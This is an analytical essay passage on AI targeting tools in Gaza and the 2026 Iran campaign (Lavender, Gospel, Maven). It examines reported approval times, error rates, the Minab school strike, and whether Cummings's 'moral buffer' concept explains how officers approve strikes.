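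A compromise that used management by exception against missiles but required approval for anything that might have people in it would not have protected either aircraft in 2003, because the computer had classified both as missiles. Hawley's early research does support the distinction. It found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because the software handled ambiguous situations badly, and the Army's original guidance was not to use that mode. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports a similar mistake in December 2024, when an American ship shot down a Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both crew members ejected safely.

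Operators may make better use of their time by questioning the classification before a countdown starts. The Army moved in this direction after 2003. Hawley says it added oversight of decisions to fire and taught trainees to query the system about what it had identified, though it did not substantially lengthen their training.

The argument from speed is also weaker for bombing buildings than for defense. If a battery's crew waits a minute for approval, the people they are defending may die. A force that wants to bomb a building can usually wait, since the building will still be there. If its operators have only a few seconds to object, that is probably because someone wants to strike more targets.

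## Approval speed and the number of targets in AI targeting tools

A force that wants to strike more targets can also keep human approval but speed it up. An officer must still approve each strike, but he may approve one every 45 seconds. Israel and the United States both use software that makes this pace possible, and both insist that people make the decisions.

Speed could create a moral buffer because it takes time to picture the people a strike would kill. An officer who studies a house for ten minutes may notice washing on the roof and wonder who lives there. In 20 seconds he can read a name and look at one photograph, so he understands less about what this strike would do, even though he still knows that bombs kill people.

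Repetition can also turn a judgment into a routine. Someone who approves a strike on a house for the first time probably finds it a grave decision, but by the three hundredth house he may think mainly about whether he has followed the procedure. Surgeons benefit from routines, so repetition alone doesn't make people careless. A routine is more worrying if it leaves out the question of whether to attack at all.

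A quota would discourage analysts from rejecting targets. If a unit owes its commander 100 targets by evening, an analyst who rejects one has to find another. An analyst who approves a target to meet the quota may feel that whoever set the number is responsible for it. The reporting on Gaza and Iran doesn't document a formal quota, though a tight deadline can have much the same effect.

Software often lists targets in a queue, with one row for each. The row for an apartment block looks like the row for an empty launcher. The officer can also see how many targets are left, and he may come to judge his day's work by how short the list is at the end.

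These are guesses about what officers feel, and there is little direct evidence for them. In Salatino and colleagues' simulated strikes, participants felt only slightly less responsible under a shorter time limit, but they didn't face a queue of hundreds of targets. Haste also causes mistakes without any moral buffer, because an officer who feels fully responsible can still lack the time to watch a video.

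### What Gospel, Lavender and Maven do

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), an Israeli AI targeting tool, proposes buildings and facilities to bomb. It generates targets "almost automatically", according to reports by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, summarised in The Conversation. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

According to Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they shared with the people in its training data, and those with high scores became potential targets. The training data reportedly included some civil defence workers as well as militants. A program trained on civil defence workers labelled as militants may give other civil defence workers high scores.

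A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, where their families are often present. An officer who checks only the name does not find out who else is in the house.

Maven labels objects in video and ranks weapons. It also has a tool named Target Workbench. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that operators use the tool to approve or reject targets, prioritise them and send orders directly to weapons.

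| System | What goes in | What comes out | Where people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Intelligence about buildings and facilities | Proposed buildings to bomb | Between the proposal and the strike |
| Lavender | Data about nearly everyone in Gaza | A score for each person, and a list of those with high scores | Between the list and the strike |
| Where's Daddy? | Names from Lavender and data on where those people are | An alert that someone has come home | Unclear from public accounts |
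| Maven | Drone and satellite images, radar, communications and other data | Labelled objects, lists of targets and ranked weapons | When someone confirms a label, approves a target or chooses a weapon |

Some human decisions also do not appear in the queue, such as the choice of the score above which Lavender's users treat a person as a potential target. Lowering that score by a few points could add thousands of names in an afternoon. The officers who receive the names can only correct that decision one person at a time.

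### Twenty seconds for each target

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972, gives the most detailed account of the human check. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to the excerpt on Progressive Hub, all six served in the war and were directly involved with AI that generated targets. Fortune said it could not verify their accounts.

By their account, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to find out why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. Longreads (2024) quotes one source who said people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and who normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking that the target was male, before authorising a bombing. Another source, whom Common Dreams identifies as B., said a person had to verify the target "for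 just a few seconds".

The Israeli military describes the same tools differently. It confirms that intelligence officers use AI but says, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), that the output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions about bombing. Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

Both accounts could be literally true. An officer who looks at a name for 20 seconds and clicks has made the decision, and the software has only advised him. The disagreement is about how much review he did before he clicked. Without revealing names, the military could do a lot to settle it by publishing how long officers spent on targets and how many they rejected.

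At one point the list reportedly contained as many as 37,000 people. Checking all of them at 20 seconds each would take

$$37{,}000 \times 20 \text{ seconds} = 740{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 206 \text{ hours}$$

With checks that took seconds, ten officers could finish the list in two and a half eight-hour shifts. At 20 minutes a name, it would take about 12,300 hours, or a little over 15 eight-hour days for 100 officers. An army fighting a war may not have 100 officers to spare, but the length of the list doesn't by itself explain why the checks were so short. According to Fortune's summary, another reason was that the officers considered most people on the list to be of low importance, which would mean the army saved time on the people whose deaths would have gained it the least.

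In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, which he said technology could remove. Although the book was not an order, it suggests that at least one senior officer saw faster approval as a goal and not just an unfortunate result of the war.

### What a 10 percent error rate means

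Abraham's sources said that Lavender was known to be right about 90 percent of the time. At that rate, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 people wrongly marked as militants. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name would review 180 names an hour, and about 18 of them would be wrong.

Checking that a target is male would catch few of these errors. Suppose that women made up one in twenty of the 3,700. A perfect check would remove 185 names and leave 3,515 men who were wrongly listed. To find those men, an officer would need evidence about what each man does, such as the intelligence that officers reportedly did not have to read.

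The 10 percent presumably refers to people on the list, since misjudging a tenth of everyone in Gaza would mean some 200,000 errors, several times the number of names on the list. The figure's reliability also depends on how the army measured it. If it checked 300 names at random and found 30 wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 14 percent, or about 2,600 to 5,100 names. If it checked only the people it had the most intelligence on, the error rate for the rest could be much higher.

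These figures don't show how many people died. Abraham's sources did not say that officers checked all 37,000 names, or that the air force bombed everyone on the list. Nover writes of strikes on "thousands" of targets. An officer may have spent 20 seconds on a name that someone else had studied for a week, although the sources' description of the early months makes this seem unlikely for most names. But a strike on a correctly identified militant at home could also kill his children, whom the error rate doesn't count.

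### From 30 to 80 targets an hour

The best-known figure for Maven's speed is that it let an officer approve 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which cuts the average time available for each target from 120 seconds to 45. The figure appears to come from Bloomberg's 2024 article on the program, in which a targeting officer estimated how many targets he could sign off with and without the software. One officer's estimate of what he could do doesn't establish what officers normally do, and the Army has apparently not published logs that would confirm the figure.

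The estimate is believable, though. Katrina Manson, as reported by GZERO Media, describes an artillery targeter, possibly the same man, who was sceptical of Maven at first but later changed his mind. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little information about why the software had flagged them.

It is less clear what he was accepting. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of Bloomberg's article, which describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. An AI program scanned satellite pictures and asked soldiers to confirm that an object, a decommissioned tank, was a target. After they agreed, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. A soldier who only has to say whether a picture shows a tank may need five seconds, so 45 would be more than enough. If the soldier also has to decide whether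 to destroy it and consider who might be standing nearby, 45 seconds is very little time.

Other figures for Maven sound even faster but count different things:

| Reported figure | Average interval | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 an hour | 120 seconds | One officer's approvals without Maven, by his estimate |
| 80 an hour | 45 seconds | The same officer's approvals with Maven |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | Tactical decisions that a commander should be able to process, as a goal |
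| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | Targets that Maven could process before it had large language models |
| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | Targets that Maven can process with them |

The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour comes from Probasco's study of the 18th Airborne Corps, which C4ISRNET quotes. One person making them all would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, or 72 seconds if 20 people shared the work. Many of the decisions may concern things other than whether to attack. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* mentions a "1,000 Decisions an hour" exercise in June 2023 and describes its purpose as making sure the corps's data was ready.

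### What an average hides

An officer who approves 80 targets an hour spends an average of 45 seconds on each, but he may divide the time unevenly. If he spends 15 seconds on each of 79 tanks in an open field, he has about 40 minutes left for the 80th target, which may be a house. An officer who spends the same time on every target approves just as many an hour but has only 45 seconds to consider the house.

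Other people may also review a target before or after the officer does. The Field Artillery Association describes a separate procedure for sensitive targets, which the corps completed within two hours in an exercise. An officer working at the pace reported for Maven could approve 160 ordinary targets in that time. If the officer's count includes targets that must still go through this procedure, the hourly figure makes the whole process look hastier than it is.

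Counting the time spent on earlier review can overstate how carefully a target was checked. Suppose an analyst spends an hour on a target and records a doubt, but the officer who approves it spends 45 seconds and has no time to read the notes. The total review time is over an hour, yet the person who could stop the strike never learned of the doubt. Several reviewers may also each assume that someone else has checked whether the intelligence is recent.

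How quickly an officer approves targets also doesn't show how many he rejects. An officer who rejects a third of 80 targets is probably making judgments, even if he makes them quickly. If he accepts all 80, the list may be excellent or he may not be examining it, and nobody can tell which without an independent check of the targets.

### What officials have confirmed about Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran. The United States called its part Operation Epic Fury. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, is the main official source on how American forces used AI in the campaign. In a video on 11 March, according to DefenseScoop, he said that American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets and that various advanced AI tools helped them sift through data. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".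 He said at a later Pentagon briefing that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

Cooper did not name Maven in the March statement. Central Command's fact sheets don't name it either, according to Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, though they mention unlisted "special capabilities." The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) therefore writes that one can assume Maven played a central role. This is a good assumption because American commands use the software widely and many people have since described its use in the campaign, though mostly anonymously.

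Most accounts also rely on press reports for the number of targets on the first day. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) attributes its figure of 1,000 targets in 24 hours to The Washington Post, while The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer, says American forces "reportedly" hit more than 1,000. CSIS states the figure without qualification and calls it ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't give the earlier figure. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, mentions the 1,000 targets while describing a joint American and Israeli attack, so it isn't always clear whose strikes the number covers.

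The Washington Institute, citing a Central Command fact sheet, puts the campaign's total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. O'Connor says the total reached 13,000 after one month. The averages are therefore about 340 and 430 targets a day, both reasonably consistent with a CSIS estimate, reported by Newsmax, that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

How people reviewed these targets is much harder to establish. Cooper gave assurances about who decides, but no approval times or rejection rates. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the degree of human oversight of the AI functions in Iran "remains unclear".

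### The pace of strikes and the pace of approval

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long anyone had to approve each strike, because planners prepared at least some of the first day's targets in advance, and several people can review targets at once.

The totals show that officers could have approved this many strikes without deciding on each one within seconds. At 30 targets an hour, the supposed pace without Maven, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in about 33 hours, and two could do it in about 17. Approving 13,000 would take one officer 433 hours, or a little over 11 hours a day for 38 days. Ten officers working eight hours a day over the same period could spend 14 minutes on each target, or seven minutes if they rejected as many as they approved.

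So faster approval can't be the main reason American forces could strike so many targets. Before an officer can approve a target, someone has to find it, gather intelligence on it and match it with a weapon, and Maven seems to have saved most of the time in those steps. If officers approved targets in Iran in less than a minute, which nobody has documented, that was because their superiors chose to assign few people to the work or set a short deadline.

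GZERO Media's figure of 5,000 targets a day is the number Maven could process. American forces struck far fewer, around 340 a day, so the software could have offered about 15 targets for every one they hit. Commanders might have picked only the clearest cases from a much larger pool, or the system may never have run near its capacity. Public figures are not enough to tell which.

### The school in Minab

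On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles, the type of weapon in Cummings's early research, hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in March lawmakers asked whether Maven had picked the school and whether a person had verified the target.

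The most detailed answers come from officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg for a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the U.S. military's main intelligence database still classified the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that workers had finished walls and entrances separating the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

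The site went into Maven with other potential targets and was recommended for the first day. The officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming attack left less time to finalise targets. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, including assessing how they fit the aims of an operation. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes.

The school therefore got more than a 20-second glance from one officer. It passed through the usual series of reviews, which traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The officials described a build-up of small failures. Some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Their mistake resembles Ben's, since they trusted the software to do a job that nobody had given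 it. The mistake doesn't show whether they felt any less responsible for the strike.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. That is a fair point about the wrong entry, which existed long before anyone put it into Maven. But an imagery specialist with ten minutes and a recent picture would have had a good chance of noticing a school. The hours staff used to spend on a target list gave people more opportunities to look at a recent picture, even if the purpose wasn't to look for schools.

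Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. According to the officials, nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and one would have included mapping civilian life around the target. It's uncertain whether a review would have caught the error.

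United Nations investigators went further than the anonymous officials and concluded on the record that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. They found that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to delay their own report until after the midterms at the earliest, although people familiar with the investigation said it had been almost complete for months. Officially, the investigation was still under way. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand over the report. News coverage through late November gives no sign that the Pentagon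 had handed it over, so the account of over-reliance on AI has no published document to support it.

### The case for faster tools

Defenders of these systems can reply that less clerical work leaves people more time for hard decisions. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such technology, people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. CSIS, which quotes him, argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgment.

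The older process did not ensure careful thought either. Probasco's study, as quoted by C4ISRNET, describes the work without Maven as manual, inefficient and open to error at every stage, from collecting data to granting permission. Copying coordinates by hand between systems gives nobody time to reflect, and a mistake can send a missile to the wrong address. A 2026 CSET report on uses of such software beyond targeting examined ammunition supply and air mission planning, and concluded that software could make both faster with fewer people while maintaining quality and human judgment.

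Software can also do some of the checking. After Minab, Palantir reportedly added features to Maven that review the intelligence on a target again and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. A tool that flagged a soccer pitch and painted walls as unusual for a Revolutionary Guard facility might have saved the school.

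But a commander can use the time saved in more than one way. Suppose an officer reviews 30 targets an hour, three of them hard cases, and spends two minutes on each. New software lets him review an easy target in 30 seconds. The last column shows how long he then has for each hard one.

| What the commander does | Targets an hour | Hard cases | Time for each hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 30 | 3 | 2 minutes |
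| Keeps the number of targets the same | 30 | 3 | 15.5 minutes |
| Raises the number of targets | 80 | 8 | 3 minutes |

With the software, hard cases get more time than before in both situations, so the reply has some merit even if the number of targets rises. But nearly all of the benefit has gone into more strikes, and the officer now makes eight difficult decisions an hour instead of three.

He may also have fewer colleagues. In exercises with Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq invasion that had more than 2,000. If those 2,000 spent 3 percent of their time on analysis, as Cukor's figure suggests, the analysis alone would have been full-time work for 60 people. Twenty people could do at most a third of it, even if software gathered all the data. Cukor's figure is rough, and the 2003 cell had to cover a wide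 area in a real war, but a hundredfold cut in staff is too large to come only from sparing people the search for data. The software must also do some of the analysis, or people must do less of it.

Some military leaders want speed for its own sake. Brigadier General John Cogbill of Central Command told Manson, according to Hvylya, that "shortening kill chains is universally good". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

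A strike in Syria illustrates how a tool that detects more can also leave people with more to decide in a hurry. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Manson's account of the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State. Most American surveillance was pointing at his compound when Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from work, a claim the US military rejected. If he was telling the truth, the software worked as intended when it found the vehicle, but the people who had to work out who was in it got it wrong.

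### Records that would show where the time went

Militaries probably already have much of the data needed to test the reply that these tools free time for harder cases, because software can log every click. The most useful record would be how long each officer had a target open, before and after a unit adopted the tool, with easy cases such as tanks separated from hard ones such as houses and schools. If the reply is right, officers should spend longer on the hard cases than they did before, even if their average time per target falls. Equally short times for tanks and houses would be strong evidence against it.

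Approval time alone doesn't show how carefully an officer reviewed a target, since he can leave it open without looking at it. Logs should also record whether he opened the video or the raw intelligence, whether he asked anyone a question, and how often he rejected targets. A military could check whether he rejected the right ones by giving a separate team a random sample of the targets and plenty of time to review them, without telling the team what he decided. It could also include targets with known errors in an exercise and count how many each officer catches.

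For every strike, the records would have to include who reviewed it at each stage, how much each reviewer knew about the others' doubts, and how old the newest image was. For Minab, such records would show whether anyone looked at an image of the site in the days before the attack. Staffing figures matter too, because a unit that saves a thousand hours of work but then loses most of its reviewers has no extra time for harder cases.

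Outsiders can't yet do any of this for Maven. Shabibi reports that even the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that involved its algorithms remains classified. He compared early use of the software in Somalia with civilian harm there and found no evidence that it had reduced the harm. But he didn't know which strikes involved Maven, so he could not separate its effect from that of other changes in the war.

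## Whether the concept explains what happens with AI targeting tools

A log can record that an officer spent 20 seconds on a target and never opened the video, but not whose decision he thought it was. Writers on military AI have still argued that targeting software distances people from killing. Some of what they describe sounds very much like a moral buffer, though they mostly use other terms.

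### Cummings's term and similar ones

Cummings applied the term to highly autonomous weapons and swarms in 2004, long before Lavender. Later writers have often cited her for other work. *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (Schwarz) and *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) cite her paper on automation bias and do not mention the moral buffer. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, cites a 2004 work of hers for the point that human oversight may be "more formal than meaningful". She published on both automation bias and the moral buffer that year, and the point would fit either subject.

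Others have coined their own terms. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns of "moral outsourcing", in which people under stress leave ethical and legal responsibility to a system that seems objective. Filler's "moral insulation", in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, comes closest to Cummings, nearly matching her definition of a moral buffer. Filler argues that layers of computation, confidence scores and validation checks can let leaders experience violence "as technically authorized rather than personally owned".

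Filler, however, is mainly concerned with commanders. Senior leaders may plead that they knew too little about a system or had too little control over it, which shifts the blame to their subordinates. The commander then has the moral buffer, and the operator is in something like Elish's moral crumple zone. In Cummings's account, the person who uses the interface feels less responsible, but if Filler is right, the person the software distances most may be a commander who never uses it.

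### Whether an operator can still be responsible

Schwarz asks whether someone working inside such a system can act as a moral agent, even when the system only offers an operator a list of objects to choose from. Drawing on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, she says that to be a moral agent, a person must see themselves as one, know enough to foresee the outcome, and decide by a process that is their own.

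She thinks software undermines this partly because of how people reason when they use computers. They tend to reason quickly and automatically, fitting fragments into a familiar story and ignoring missing evidence. They also treat an opaque machine as an expert with intentions.

Operators may also not know what a recommendation is based on. Schwarz describes a neural network that seemed to distinguish wolves from dogs but had learned to detect snow in the background. Operators who receive a questionable order from a human commander probably know something about the commander's training and prejudices, and can judge whether to challenge the order. They rarely know that much about an algorithm. The software works so fast that they have little time to find out, and its predictions put them under pressure to act before the threat arrives.

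Much of Schwarz's argument is therefore about how a tool could reduce an operator's actual responsibility, by denying him knowledge and time, while Cummings wanted to explain how an operator could feel less responsible than he is. The two arguments overlap where operators treat the machine as an authority. Schwarz's evidence for this includes a 2017 study in which military personnel perceived autonomous weapons as having a mind. The study was a master's thesis, and its finding may not apply to targeting tools, since people may see a mind in a weapon that searches for targets by itself without seeing one in a list of names.

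She also fears that people's capacity for moral judgment will waste away if they seldom use it. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, develop this idea from Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it. An officer who keeps deferring to software loses that practice, even if the software is more accurate than he is. They call the result "moral deskilling".

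Deskilling would be a slower kind of harm than the one Cummings described. If a display creates a moral buffer, replacing it should help fairly soon, but an officer who has lost the habit of judging would still judge badly with a better display, or with none. Ringquist and Thompson report no measurements of deskilling, and they decline to say whether it affected Israeli officers in Gaza. A military could test for deskilling by giving the same paper file to officers who have used a targeting tool for years and to equally experienced officers who haven't.

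### Cold violence

Renic and Schwarz start from the history of organised killing and use three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman identified in 1973 as weakening people's restraint against violence. *Authorization* lets people leave moral decisions to a superior. *Routinization* gives them fewer occasions to ask moral questions and keeps their attention on the details of the job. *Dehumanization* excludes victims from the group to whom moral rules apply, and Kelman thought it also made perpetrators stop acting on their own values.

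Renic and Schwarz argue that AI strengthens all three. The authority comes from the machine's apparent superiority rather than from anyone's rank, so even a senior officer may hesitate to challenge it. Classification turns a person into a pattern in data. They quote an American intelligence source who said that people hunted by drones became just a "selector" to an analyst, and that the hunters eventually stopped calling them by name.

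Renic and Schwarz's most useful example, the Vietnam War, involves no AI. The American military measured success by the number of enemies killed, and its forces often defined the enemy so broadly that ordinary clothing could make someone a suspect. An army medic called the result "a real incentivizing of death". Many of the soldiers who killed were close enough to see their victims, so an organisation can evidently weaken restraint without a remote interface. If a body count and a loose definition of the enemy could weaken restraint in Vietnam, they could presumably do so in Gaza even if the target lists were on paper. Renic and Schwarz's argument is therefore broader than Cummings's, but designers can do less about the problem it describes.

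Renic and Schwarz chose cases in which systematic killing went terribly wrong, including colonial wars and the Nazi camps, though they deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to these. The cases don't show how often such outcomes occur, and Renic and Schwarz accept that much military organisation is unproblematic. They also write mainly about weapons that select and attack targets without a person, and extend their conclusion to "AI-infused killing more broadly" only at the end.

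They say in a footnote that dehumanization in the American drone programme worked mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts emphasize how intimate and stressful the strikes were. The people at the screens may therefore have been less distant from the victims than the people who set the rules.

### The human in the loop as an alibi

Armed forces often answer criticism of these tools by saying that a human makes the decision. Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, argues that in Gaza this answer has become "a de facto alibi" for mass killing. He points to threshold values, the scores above which software treats someone as a target. To the extent that people intervened, he writes, they appear to have widened the category of targets instead of questioning it.

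Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, makes a legal version of the argument. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Villar thinks such a red line wrongly suggests that human authorisation is the main safeguard. A civilian, for example, loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in hostilities, so an officer has to know what the person is doing and in what circumstances. Software that only displays information can help with this, but in her view, software that turns the information into a finished target hides the context the officer needs, and his approval gives the strike an "illusory" legitimacy.

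An officer with a moral buffer feels less responsible because they think the computer made the decision. An alibi is a claim made to other people, as when a spokesman tells the public that the officer decided. An army could benefit from both at once. But the alibi would work just as well if every officer felt fully responsible, so evidence of an alibi is not evidence of a moral buffer.

A Maven user with the time and the right access can open the drone video behind a label, so Villar overstates her case when she says that finished targets prevent operators from understanding the context. She also treats decision support as an attempt to win public acceptance, but gives no evidence that its designers or buyers had this motive. Downey's point about thresholds implies that people made some of the most important decisions earlier and out of sight, which weakens his claim that the human safeguard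 is "nothing more than a convenient fallacy".

Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, explains how an operator's approval could become meaningless without anyone intending it. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. If the operators keep rejecting correct recommendations, the developers change the training or the display until the operators accept them. She imagines testers who distrust the software whenever a legitimate target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. When the developers remove the misleading information, the testers make the right choice more often.

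Davidovic's example is closer to Cummings's concern than she seems to notice. The false school bus was a cue that made people hesitate. If a real bus later stops beside a target, the new display may hide it too. The developers would have improved the operators' accuracy in the test by removing a reason to think about children. Faas and colleagues describe a similar dilemma, in which restricting an overseer's choices makes a system safer but undermines the responsibility that was the reason for having one.

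### From one missile to a list of people

A list of proposed targets differs in important ways from the Tomahawk interface that Cummings started from.

| | Redirecting a Tomahawk | Approving targets from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Remote action | The operator works at a screen, far from the target | The same |
| Machine recommendation | Some versions of the display mark the best missile | Software proposes a person or building |
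| Time pressure | The missile may soon be unable to switch targets | A commander wants more strikes, sooner |
| Question for the operator | Which missile should hit this target? | Should anyone attack this person or building? |
| People involved | One operator, with orders from superiors | Analysts, officers, lawyers, commanders and whoever set the threshold |
| Likely mistake | Sending the wrong missile | Killing the wrong person |

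The findings about automation bias apply fairly well to AI targeting tools, because in both cases a person has to notice that a recommendation is wrong. The time pressure is only partly similar. A missile's fuel limits how long its operator has to decide, and that limit can't be changed in flight, while a commander using AI targeting tools can extend a deadline or assign more officers.

The biggest difference is the question the operator has to answer. An operator who picks a missile can regard the work as technical because someone else has already chosen the target. An officer working from a target list has to decide whether to bomb a man's house, which is plainly a moral question. He may find that question harder to put out of his mind, but he also has more to gain from doing so. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether a moral buffer would be stronger or weaker with a target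 list.

The number of people involved also limits what the concept can explain. Filler describes how software splits a strike into small steps, such as collecting, classifying and scoring data, so that each person feels like a technician. An officer often can't see the other steps, let alone correct them. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes an Israeli tool that monitored the evacuation of parts of northern Gaza by tracking mobile phones. If that tool misses families without working phones, an officer who believes the district is empty may approve a strike that kills them, however seriously he takes his job.

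The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* makes the same point using the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm, which has nearly a dozen objectives, each with several phases of work. Protecting civilians depends on many procedures far from the battlefield. The moral buffer may help to explain what one person does in one of those procedures, but it would be a mistake to use it to explain the whole system.

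### The opposite prediction

Some writers expect operators to feel more responsible when a machine acts for them. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, calls this "moral enmeshment". He borrows the philosopher Bruno Latour's example of a chimpanzee knocking down a banana with a stick. Latour says the chimp and the stick reach the banana together, as a new unit. Alexander thinks a Marine and his rifle form a similar unit, which is why the Marine feels responsible for where the bullet goes even though he can't control it after firing. He also compares the operator of an autonomous weapon to a commander, who feels responsible for what his troops do without him.

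If Alexander is right, autonomous weapons could cause moral injury, which is lasting damage to people's conscience from doing or failing to prevent something they believe is wrong. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about people who work with swarms of machines in crises, likewise holds that distance can add moral weight. Operators may feel remorse even when they broke no rule and nobody holds them responsible.

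Alexander presents his argument as a theoretical exploration, and he writes about people who send out autonomous weapons. An officer who receives names from a database he has never seen has less reason to feel at one with the software than a Marine has to feel at one with the rifle he has trained with for years.

Enmeshment and a moral buffer could also affect the same officer at different times. He may feel very little when he clicks "approve", because the software's recommendation seems to be enough, and then feel terrible when he learns who was in the house. Later distress therefore doesn't prove that he had no moral buffer when he made the decision.

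### The rules may explain the deaths

The strongest reason to doubt that moral buffers explain much of the killing in Gaza is that orders alone may explain it. Suppose a commander allows ten civilian deaths for every low-ranking militant. An officer who studies each strike for an hour, feels fully responsible for it and obeys the rule will still approve strikes that kill families.

There is evidence for this explanation. Downey recalls the Dahiya doctrine, named after a district of Beirut that Israel bombed in 2006. Gadi Eisenkot, an Israeli general, promised disproportionate force against any village from which someone fired on Israel, and added, "This is not a recommendation. This is a plan." Gospel was in service by 2021 at the latest, but a willingness to destroy civilian areas did not require it. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* stresses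 that Israel does not rely on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. +972's own sources say the army chose to give officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists.

People still have to carry out a rule, and some would refuse if they thought of the strike as their own. An invented example shows how much might depend on the rules and on the officer. Out of 1,000 proposed strikes, loose rules allow 900 and strict rules allow 400. A careful officer rejects every forbidden strike and, under the loose rules, 50 permitted ones that he thinks are wrong. He approves 850 strikes under the loose rules and 400 under the strict rules. An officer with a moral buffer approves every permitted strike and, because he checks less, 40 percent of the forbidden ones, which comes to 940 under the loose rules and 640 under the strict rules.

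| | Careful officer | Officer with a moral buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Loose rules | 850 strikes | 940 strikes |
| Strict rules | 400 strikes | 640 strikes |

In this example, the moral buffer adds 90 strikes under loose rules and 240 under strict ones. It adds more under strict rules because there are more bad targets for the officer to catch. Policy still matters more than the buffer, since tightening the rules prevents 300 strikes even if the officer stays just as distant. If the rules in Gaza were as permissive as +972's sources suggest, moral buffers may have made little difference there, and they could make a larger one in an army with stricter rules.

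Moral buffers can also affect the people who set the rules for targeting tools. A commander who lowers the threshold for marking someone as a target sees a number change on a screen but never sees the names this adds to the list. Policy and psychology would then both be part of the explanation for what happens with these tools, though hardly anyone has studied the commanders.

### Anger and revenge

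Israeli officers chose targets after an attack that, according to Downey, killed 1,195 people, 815 of them civilians. Two days later, Defence Minister Yoav Gallant said that Israel was fighting "human animals", a remark that had nothing to do with a computer interface. Officers who had lost friends may have approved strikes because they wanted revenge, which is nearly the opposite of detachment.

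An Israeli military source quoted by the Prindle Institute (2024), an ethics centre, said he trusted a statistical mechanism far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He also said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

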